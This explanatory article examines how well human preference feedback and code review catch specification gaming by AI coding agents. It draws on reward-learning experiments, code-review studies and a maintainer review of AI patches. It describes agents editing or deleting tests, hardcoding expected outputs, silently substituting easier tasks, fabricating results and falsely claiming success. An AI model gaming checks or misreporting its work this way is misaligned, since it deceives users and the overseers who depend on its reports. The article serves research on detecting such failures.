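# Human preference feedback on long agent trajectories as a check on specification gaming

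## What are preference feedback and specification gaming?

Preference feedback is human judgement about which of two behaviours or outputs is better. Developers use it to train or evaluate AI systems, most often where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. The people who give these judgements are called raters. Specification gaming occurs when a system scores well on the measure of a task without doing what the task's author wanted. For example, a robot that earns points whenever its camera detects no dirt can earn them by covering the camera.

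Preference feedback can catch specification gaming because a rater who watches the robot can see that the floor is still dirty and prefer a run in which the robot cleans it. Raters in early experiments compared video clips one or two seconds long. Many AI systems now work as agents. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives a task, runs commands, edits files and reads the results, sometimes over hundreds of steps, before it reports back. A rater may see only the final message.

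### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to receive more of it. Somebody has to supply that number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots with a reward learned from human choices. Their method runs three processes side by side:

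1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the score that a separate network, the reward model, predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short segments from those runs and sends them to a rater, who prefers one, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare.
3. A further training step adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices that raters have made so far.

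Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. The feedback loop continued during training, so raters judged the agent's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The link between choices and scores comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical method for ranking items from pairwise contests. The reward model gives each behaviour a number r. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference:

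P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that the rater chooses A. The reward model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. In the second case, training lowers A's score relative to B's, possibly until B scores higher. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

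In the 2017 method, r(A) is the sum of the rewards predicted for every step in the segment, so a single choice provides information about the total but not about which step earned it. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the weakness of judging a whole output at once, because the feedback is easy to collect but hard to trace to its cause.

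Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from passing 0.95. This accounts only for random errors. If raters keep preferring the same kind of bad work because it looks good, the formula doesn't correct for their mistake, and the reward model learns it as a preference.

### One task and several ways to game it

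Suppose a user asks an agent to make a date parser handle leap years. The parser is a function that turns text such as "2024-02-29" into a date. It allows February only 28 days, so it stops with an error on every leap day. The project has tests, short programs that run the parser and compare its answer with the expected one. One test checks that the parser reads 2024-02-29 as 29 February 2024, and another checks that it rejects 2023-02-29.

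An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, including its messages, commands, file edits, tool outputs and final report. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as the alternating sequence of states, actions and observations from the first step to the last.

An honest agent adds the calendar rule (a year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except for century years that 400 does not divide), runs both tests and reports that they pass. If it cannot get the rule to work, it reports that the 2024 test still fails. Reporting failure earns a poor score, which makes the other options attractive.

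In a *test edit*, the agent changes, disables or weakens the tests. It might delete the 2024 test, or rewrite it to expect an error. All the tests then pass, but the parser is still broken.

*Hardcoded output* is code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs instead of computing them. Here the agent adds a line that returns 29 February 2024 whenever the input is "2024-02-29". Both tests pass, but the parser still fails on 2028-02-29.

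*Silent task substitution* means doing an easier or different task without saying so. For example, an agent makes the parser turn every 29 February into 28 February and reports that leap days no longer crash the program. The report is true, but the user wanted correct dates. Both tests would expose the substitution, so it fools only a rater who does not run them.

A *false success claim* is a report that the task is done or checked when the record or the resulting state shows otherwise. For example, an agent writes a faulty rule, skips the two tests or sees one fail, and reports that both pass. The kinds often occur together. An agent that hardcodes one date and reports that the parser handles leap years has also made a false success claim.

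A *silent defect*, unlike gaming, is an ordinary mistake that the visible tests do not reveal. If the agent writes a leap-year rule that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, both tests pass and the agent accurately reports this, but the parser now accepts 29 February 1900, even though 1900 was not a leap year. Such a defect may harm the user as much as gaming does.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "specification gaming" for the broad failure and "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, though many writers treat the two as synonyms. Thaman's categories include tampering, which covers test edits, and special-casing, which covers hardcoded output. In one of Thaman's cases, an agent running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a machine learning model in five steps. The agent read the program that checked submissions and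 worked out that the program never loaded the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

Laboratories find the same behaviours in their own training runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists edited or deleted tests, silently reinterpreted problems and fabricated execution output among the behaviours observed, but gives no frequencies. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), gives figures for one of the team's models. An automated review flagged suspected overfitting to visible tests in 30% of training runs and suspected tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.7%. The team had already closed some known loopholes by then, and the flagged runs passed the final check less often than the average run.

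Rates across models depend heavily on the tasks. Thaman measured exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs across 13 models. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the AI security company Gray Swan recorded a much wider range on its own scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What a rater sees

A rater may receive the agent's final report, the code changes (the lines the agent added and removed), or the whole trajectory, and the leap-year task looks different in each.

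| The agent's run | Final report | Code changes | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | Both tests pass | The calendar rule | A test run with two passes |
| Honest failure | The 2024 test still fails | An unfinished rule | Test runs with a failure |
| Test edit | Both tests pass | The altered test | A failing run, then the edit |
| Hardcoded output | Both tests pass | A special case for one date | A failing run, then the special case |
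| Silent task substitution | Leap days no longer crash the program | 29 February becomes 28 February | Attempts at the real rule, then the easier change |
| False success claim | Both tests pass | A plausible rule with a mistake | A failing test run, or none |

Four of the six reports are identical. A rater can use the code changes to tell the test edit and the hardcoded date from the honest fix, provided they open the test file and recognise the special case. The code changes help little with the false success claim, which the rater can catch only by reading the trajectory or running the tests.

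Some shortcuts leave no trace in the code. An agent could copy the finished fix from a later version of the project, and the result would match an honest fix line for line. The Qwen Team points out that running a test suite on the final files can show that they pass, but not how the agent produced them. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports on an audit by the software company Cursor, which built an agent to read trajectories from a coding benchmark. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. A user who only wants a working parser may not mind that, but it invalidates the result of a benchmark meant to measure skill.

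The trajectory holds the most evidence and takes the longest to read. Wang and colleagues left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because they believed no person or model reads that much in one pass.

### Detection, false approval and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 runs of the leap-year task. The agent gamed 20 of them and left the parser wrong; the other 80 are honest and correct. Of the 20 gamed runs, the reviewer identifies 8 as gamed, rejects 3 only because the code is untidy, and approves 9. The detection rate, the share of gamed or defective work that a reviewer identifies as such, is 8 in 20, or 40%. The false approval rate, the share of wrong work that a reviewer accepts as correct, is 9 in 20, or 45%. The two rates don't add up to 100% because the 3 untidy runs were neither identified as gamed nor approved. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 4 of the 80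 honest runs as gamed, the false alarm rate is 5%.

Even with a low false alarm rate, most flags can be wrong when gaming is rare. With the same reviewer and only 2 gamed runs in 100, about six in seven flags would be on honest runs.

Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. The Qwen Team uses it for a wrong solution that passes the tests, and some studies of raters similarly call the false approval rate the human false positive rate. Thaman uses it for an honest run that a detector flags. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found 3 such cases, all borderline, and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. Those 3 cases are 6% of the flagged runs, which is different from a false alarm rate, the share of all honest runs that get flagged.

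### Where people judge agents now

Automatic checks supply most of the reward in agent training. The Qwen Team writes that the vast majority of agent training relies on test suites to decide whether the agent completed the task, because expert review is faithful and hard to game but cannot scale. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes training on synthesized tests with no reward model.

When a learned judge is used, it has often learned from tests too. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to read a coding agent's trajectory and answer yes or no. The model gets a reward of +1 when its answer matches the unit tests and −1 when it does not. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses learned judges for comparison, including one that predicts whether a finished trajectory will resolve the task and one that learns from the final results of automatic checks. A judge trained this way can miss what its tests miss.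 If the only tests were the two in the leap-year example, training would reward the judge for approving the hardcoded date.

People still take part in this process, often indirectly, by writing the checks or working as paid raters. *RLAnything* (2026) notes that evaluation scripts for tasks in which an agent operates a graphical interface are typically handmade, which limits how many training tasks developers can build. Anthropic uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but its description does not specify whether they compare single answers or whole agent runs. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful change in the training section of a later Anthropic system card.

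Users can also judge an agent's work. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work, and had a language model label each user reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team trained on these labels directly instead of fitting a reward model, because a stronger agent would learn to exploit the gap between that model and what users want. It reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including 13.3 percentage points on one, and considers users' verdicts fairly robust because they rest on whether the work was useful. That reasoning applies only to faults the engineer notices. An engineer who misses a hardcoded leap day has no reason to complain, and the team's preference training leaves out neutral replies.

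People at Anthropic also audit training records, with models doing most of the reading. For Claude Opus 5, the company used an older model to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. Various Claude models then read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims directly. Anthropic did this to find out what Opus 5 had learned to do, and does not describe the review as a source of reward.

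Human comparisons are still common in evaluating coding models, mostly on short pieces of work. *BigCodeArena* (2025) ranks ten models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to 4,731 user votes and discards conversations in which nobody ran the code. Copilot Arena, a code editor extension, shows programmers two completions for a passage of code and records which one they accept. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only the cases where the programmer took the second option, since people may accept the first without looking at the other. A recorded preference therefore does not prove that anybody compared the options, even when they are two short passages side by side.

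Language models have begun to replace human raters here too. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes an automated version of BigCodeArena in which a strong language model replaces the voters to avoid the cost of collecting their preferences. *AgentLens* (2026) uses a language model to compare pairs of entire agent trajectories. The model receives both trajectories and an earlier review of each, then picks a winner on one quality at a time, such as compliance with instructions or the quality of the tests.

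## How well did raters catch exploits in short episodes?

In the early experiments, researchers did not measure what share of exploits raters caught. They reported game scores, label counts and a handful of exploits. New comparisons corrected the exploits that came from gaps in the reward model, but not those that raters kept preferring. These results date from 2017 and 2018, when the agents were small neural networks that played Atari games or moved simulated robots. Their tasks did not include tests they could edit or reports they had to write.

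### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who did not know the algorithm, gave them one or two sentences about each task and showed them pairs of clips. The contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. They played each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it. The researchers asked them to choose the clip in which better things happen and to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip". They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives left.

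With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame.

The games and robot tasks came with a true reward, such as the game score, which the researchers hid from agents trained on human labels and used to measure the result. They also trained some agents directly on the true reward and others on synthetic labels, which came from a program that always preferred whichever of two clips had the higher true reward. Comparing human labels with synthetic ones gives some idea of how much worse agents do when a person does the judging.

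On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did better than synthetic ones because the instructions asked raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which proved to be a useful hint.

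The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Enduro, a driving game, they beat agents trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm, because raters rewarded progress towards passing a car, while the score counts only cars passed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the same work, lists Qbert and Breakout as games where the method did not work at all.

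The method also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. Backflips suit this method because anyone can recognise one in a second or two.

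Labels were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

### What happened when the labels stopped

In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. The agents did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

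This happens because an agent changes as it learns. Early labels cover a beginner's play. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate and sometimes predicts too high a reward. Reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards whatever scores best, so the agent tends to find these overestimates. In Pong, a beginner loses points constantly and rarely wins one, which probably explains why the reward model learned to penalise losing but learned little about scoring.

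New labels break this cycle. If the agent has settled into endless volleys, the next batch of clips is full of them. Raters prefer a clip of the agent winning a point to a clip of a volley, so the reward model learns to score volleys lower. This only works if the agent sometimes wins a point, because otherwise raters have nothing better to compare the volleys with.

In this variant, a program generated synthetic labels from the true score, so the labels did not depend on how the agent's behavior looked. The result is therefore evidence that fresh labels repair a reward model, but not that people notice exploits.

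### Nine Atari games in 2018

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to the comparisons. They used six of the earlier games and three new ones, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring. Training had four steps:

1. An expert game tester played between three and nine episodes of each game.
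2. The agent learned to imitate the expert.
3. A rater (usually the synthetic program, sometimes a contractor) compared 500 pairs of clips from the agent's early play, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, and the reward model learned from the choices.
4. The agent trained on the predicted reward for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, while the rater labelled new pairs and the reward model was updated. The full schedule had 6,800 labels.

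The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outperformed humans in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Raters can only compare what the agent has already done, so their choices can't reinforce a good move it never makes.

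Ibarz and colleagues then tested frozen reward models more severely than the 2017 study had. They took the reward model from the best run of each game, trained on the full schedule of labels, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with fresh labels, though it might have been expected to learn faster. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

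The paper links to videos of these exploits and identifies imprecise timing as one cause. A reward model trained on clips learns roughly, but not exactly, when points arrive. If it gives reward slightly too early, for example, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the event without completing it.

With fresh labels, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, and concluded that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevented it in Atari games.

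Two details limit that conclusion. Raters saw at most 340,000 of 50 million steps (0.7%), in clips the system picked at random. An exploit that takes up a tenth of the agent's play appears in about one pair in five, so raters see it quickly. An exploit in one clip out of a thousand appears in one pair out of 500, or only about 14 pairs over the full schedule. The frozen models also seem to have come from runs with synthetic labels, because the researchers selected the best of several runs and had only one human-labeled run per game. As in 2017, the clearest demonstration that fresh labels fix exploits came from synthetic labels that always matched the true score.

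### Errors by the raters

Ibarz and colleagues found that contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. To see how much this mattered, they added errors to the synthetic labels at different rates. Errors at the human rate had little effect on performance in most games but seriously harmed it in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and each informative label matters more. The contractors' error rate covers comparisons of ordinary play, so it doesn't measure how often they missed an exploit.

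Consistent errors did more harm than random ones. In Pong and Breakout, the human rater cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this and sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The rater also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, but this trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

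These runs had fresh labels throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the rater's goal and the game's, and do not count them as reward hacking. But an agent that drops the ball to earn an easy hit is gaming its reward by most definitions. More labels from the same rater could not have fixed the problem, since each batch would have repeated the same preference.

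### The robot hand and the camera

In the best-known failure of the period, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters watching a flat image could not tell how far the hand was from the object, and they preferred clips in which the hand seemed to be in the right place. Each such choice trained the reward model to score this behavior higher.

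OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. It did not report how often the trick had fooled them or how many comparisons it took to train it away.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) credits the case to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, though the description is in OpenAI's post. It treats the case as a flaw in the human feedback, as distinct from a reward model that generalises badly, which further feedback can correct. More feedback could not have helped with the hand unless the raters saw something new. The same is true of any rater with a partial view, which later researchers analysed formally, and of people who rate text written by language models.

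### Conditions for successful correction

Human feedback corrected exploits when the behaviour fitted in a clip, the exploit was visible, new labels arrived quickly and the rater understood the task. The leap-year parser task, where an agent can hardcode the one leap day the tests check, only partly meets these conditions.

**The behaviour fitted in a clip.** A ship getting shot takes less than two seconds, so a rater could see the event and its result together. If the leap-year agent works for 200 steps and a rater compares windows of 25 steps, a randomly placed window has about a one in seven chance of including the step where the agent hardcodes the date, assuming that step is somewhere in the middle of the run. In most other windows, the rater would see nothing wrong. Even at the end of the run, the honest fix and the hardcoded date both finish with two passing tests.

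The 2017 instructions would make this worse. A contractor told to judge only what happens in the clip, and to ignore how the agent got there, should call those two runs a tie and should prefer the hardcoded date to an honest run that ends with a failing test. Ignoring the past was reasonable in Space Invaders because the agent couldn't reach a good position through any cheating a rater would care about, but in a coding task the cheating happens in the earlier steps.

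**The exploit was visible.** This was partly by design in the 2017 study. The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A person cannot see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty, leaving only the parts of the goal that a rater could judge by eye.

In the leap-year task, a rater who reads only the final report cannot see the special case, just as OpenAI's evaluators could not see the gap between the hand and the object. Showing the rater the parser's answer for a date the tests don't cover would help in the same way as OpenAI's white lines.

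In 2018, contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps, equal to some 22 hours of play. That was fast enough because the whole run lasted 50 million steps and nothing the agent did in the meantime mattered outside the game.

The two tests in the leap-year task act like a frozen reward model, because a hardcoded date will pass both every time until somebody adds a third test. Human raters could correct this, but reading agent runs is slow. If comparing two runs took ten minutes, 5,500 comparisons would take more than 900 hours, compared with roughly five hours for the Atari clips. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already warned in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that giving relevant feedback in time could be prohibitively expensive. They suggested that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, for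 example by estimating its own uncertainty. This would help when the agent is confused, but it is less clear that it would help with a hardcoded date, because the agent may have no doubt that the tests will pass.

**The rater understood the task.** Five minutes of play was enough to learn what good play looks like in most Atari games, but the Pong and Breakout results suggest that raters could still value the wrong thing. OpenAI wrote that its algorithm's performance is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

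A rater who does not know about the exception for century years may see the correct leap-year rule as needlessly complicated and prefer the simpler code. Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, but they listed exceptions, including highly technical or complex work and work with delayed effects. They wrote that reward modelling with unaided human raters could not handle such tasks. The hardcoded date has a delayed effect because the parser fails only when somebody enters a different leap day, possibly months after a rater approved the work.

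## How many defects do human code reviewers find?

In a code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change before it joins the project, then approves it or asks for corrections. The reviewer sees roughly what a rater sees when given an agent's code changes. When researchers plant ordinary bugs in a short change, a single reviewer finds about half of them. Reviewers find far fewer security flaws unless told to look for them.

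### Experiments with planted defects

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a five-file change as they normally would. Each file was 44 to 63 lines long. Participants did not know that two of the files contained a defect.

One defect was in a function that sets customer discounts. According to its documentation, members at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so members at level 2 got no discount. The other was in a function that calculates shipping costs by country. It was missing a "break" statement after the rule for the UK, so the program also ran the default rule and doubled the price.

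Fifty-two people found the discount error, 50 found the missing break, and 30 found neither. The detection rate across both defects was 48%. This probably overstates how many defects reviewers find, because the researchers excluded anyone who quit, or who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes.

Some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them in the reverse order. Participants were much more likely to miss the discount error when its file came last. The difference for the missing break was small enough to be chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern, whereas finding the discount error requires reading the documentation and comparing it with the code. Nearly three quarters of participants did not believe the position of the discount error had affected them.

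Both kinds of defect can occur in the leap-year task. Like a missing break, a line that mentions only "2024-02-29" looks odd even to someone who knows little about the project. A rule that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is more like the discount error, because the reviewer has to know the leap-year rules and notice that something is missing.

Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Files that appeared later in a change received fewer comments. Test files also received fewer, even after the researchers allowed for their position and size. Comments measure attention rather than detection, but the pattern suggests that reviewers may miss edits to tests.

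Security flaws are harder to find. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 people a 160-line code change that registers users on a website. The code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers can break. The researchers told everyone to assume the code compiled and passed its tests. They told 117 people that the researchers were interested in security, and gave 76 of them a security checklist as well. The other 33 received no further guidance.

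| Planted defect | Condition | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | File shown first | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Discount error | File shown last | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | File shown first | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Missing break | File shown last | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Password in the log | No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Password in the log | Told to focus on security | 54 of 117 (46%) |
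| Weak hash function | No mention of security | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Weak hash function | Told to focus on security | 73 of 117 (62%) |

Across the two security flaws, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5. Braz and colleagues describe this as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it).

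The checklists made no measurable difference, even a short one with only items relevant to the change. People given no instruction said they had been thinking about structure or readability, or did not know enough about security. Three said that finding the weak hash function was not their responsibility. Knowledge matters too, since two security engineers who tried the review beforehand found both flaws.

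In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, reviewers who had missed a common vulnerability looked again after being warned that the change contained one. Many then found it, but 60 people still could not.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues as evidence that finding a vulnerability may take several reviewers. None of the 30 developers they hired to review a small web application found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a high detection rate may partly reflect a willingness to flag possible problems.

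If each reviewer had an independent 48% chance of finding a defect, two reviewers would catch it 73% of the time and three would catch it 86% of the time. But if the chance were 3%, as it was for the password in the log, ten reviewers would catch it only about a quarter of the time. Groups of real reviewers probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same difficult defects.

Older research studied code inspections, a more formal process that Michael Fagan described in 1976, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. In one experiment, students using checklists found more issues and reported half as many false positives, but other experiments found no significant difference. Most teams have since replaced inspections with lighter reviews that each person does alone and in their own time, so these results may not apply to current reviews.

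### What reviewers comment on

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, by Bacchelli and Bird, examines how developers at Microsoft review code. Finding defects was the main reason programmers and managers gave for doing reviews, but only a small proportion of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned defects, and those were mostly minor logic errors. Reviews did more to spread knowledge within the team and to suggest alternative solutions. The hardest part for reviewers was understanding the change.

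Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) also drew on experience at Microsoft. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, they argued that reviews often fail to find functional problems that should block a change, and reported that about 15% of comments indicate a possible defect. Greiler made a similar point in Communications of the ACM, saying that only a very small percentage of the comments she had studied related to bugs.

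Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that the 15% figure is not a detection rate. Suppose a reviewer leaves 20 comments, three of them about defects. The reviewer found 75% of the defects if the change contained four, but 10% if it contained 30. In both cases, 15% of the comments are about defects.

The Microsoft research does show that reviewers focus largely on style and design. If raters read code the same way, a reward model trained on their preferences will learn to reward tidy code more reliably than correct code.

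### Security faults that reviewers missed

Developers of Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops, must review every change. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) searched 404,878 of these reviews. They found 516 in which a reviewer caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that turned out to contain one.

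The researchers found the caught defects by searching comments for security terms and the missed ones by tracing later bug reports back to their origin. Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered. The numbers therefore do not give a detection rate of 58%, and the study is more useful for comparing what reviewers catch with what they miss.

Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource such as memory. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 8 of 66 faults in access control. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers do well when a few lines of code reveal the problem, and badly when they would have to run the program or understand a larger part of it.

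The number of directories that a change touched was the best predictor of whether reviewers missed a defect, with more directories making a miss more likely. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when:

- the change was labelled as a bug fix, which raised the odds about four and a half times;
- they had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of that file;
- they and the author had often reviewed each other's work;
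- the review took longer.

The number of reviewers made no significant difference. People who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a defect, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that frequent reviewers get tired or hurry, or that finding security defects takes skills that ordinary reviewing does not teach. The study can't separate these explanations, and it covers a single project.

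The bug-fix result fits the experiment with security instructions. In both cases, reviewers found more when something gave them a reason to be suspicious.

### Maintainers and AI-written patches

The studies described so far examined code written by people, but METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares human reviewers with automatic tests on code written by AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), and tests check whether it works.

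METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and together they covered 95 of the problems. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before.

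The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood when the problem arose. They knew that humans had written some of the patches but not which ones. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any refusal and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable.

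The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and, depending on the model, between about a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' scores by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would refuse about half of the passing AI patches. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than by the maintainers' decisions, or 35 points higher without the adjustment.

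Maintainers refused some patches for faults the tests had missed, because the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else. They refused others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for the Claude models. The half of passing patches that they refused were therefore not all wrong. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That sample was small and not random, but it suggests that the tests pass patches they shouldn't far more often than they reject valid ones.

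The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though their own projects had once accepted all of them, which shows how noisy human judgement is. They rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. That must include about half of the ones they refused, so many of the disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that open-source patches often come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. A maintainer who sees only the final code may object to a choice that the original discussion had settled. Standards may also have changed since the patches were first accepted.

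Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers are as likely to refuse a good AI patch as a good human one. That may be wrong, because maintainers could have remembered some of the human patches or recognised the style of AI-written code. The 68% figure also comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 54% and 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

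It is also hard to tell strict maintainers from strict projects. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 43 points for pytest and 18 for scikit-learn, but one person judged all the pytest patches. Two maintainers split the scikit-learn patches, so the study does not show how often they would agree about the same patch.

The agents had one attempt at each problem and could not respond to criticism, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the faults and warns that newer models might perform differently.

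### How far the baseline applies to raters

Studies of people who supervise a coding agent live, or who review code with help from a model critic, are closer to what raters do than studies of ordinary code review. Code review is still a useful baseline, but there are reasons to expect raters to do either worse or better than reviewers.

Most reviewers at work know the project, and in Chromium OS, reviewers who knew the file tended to catch more defects. A paid rater may be seeing the code for the first time. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain low detection, though, because the participants who found about half of the planted bugs had never seen the code before either. The size of the task may matter more. The human patches in the METR study changed about 17 lines on average, which a rater can read carefully, but a rater may not be able to read a trajectory of several hundred steps with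 the same care.

Reviewers also expect good faith. Of the participants who missed the weak hash function, one had assumed that another part of the software could change the setting, and another that somebody else would assess security. Those are sensible assumptions about a colleague's work. The planted defects were common mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, whereas training pushes an agent to produce whatever its tests or raters will accept.

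This matters even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose half of an agent's exploits are obvious and raters catch 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and raters catch 20%, for an overall detection rate of 50%. If training removed every exploit that raters caught and left the rest, four fifths of the remaining exploits would be subtle, and the detection rate would fall to 32%. Planted defects aren't filtered this way, so experiments that use them may overstate how well raters do against a trained agent.

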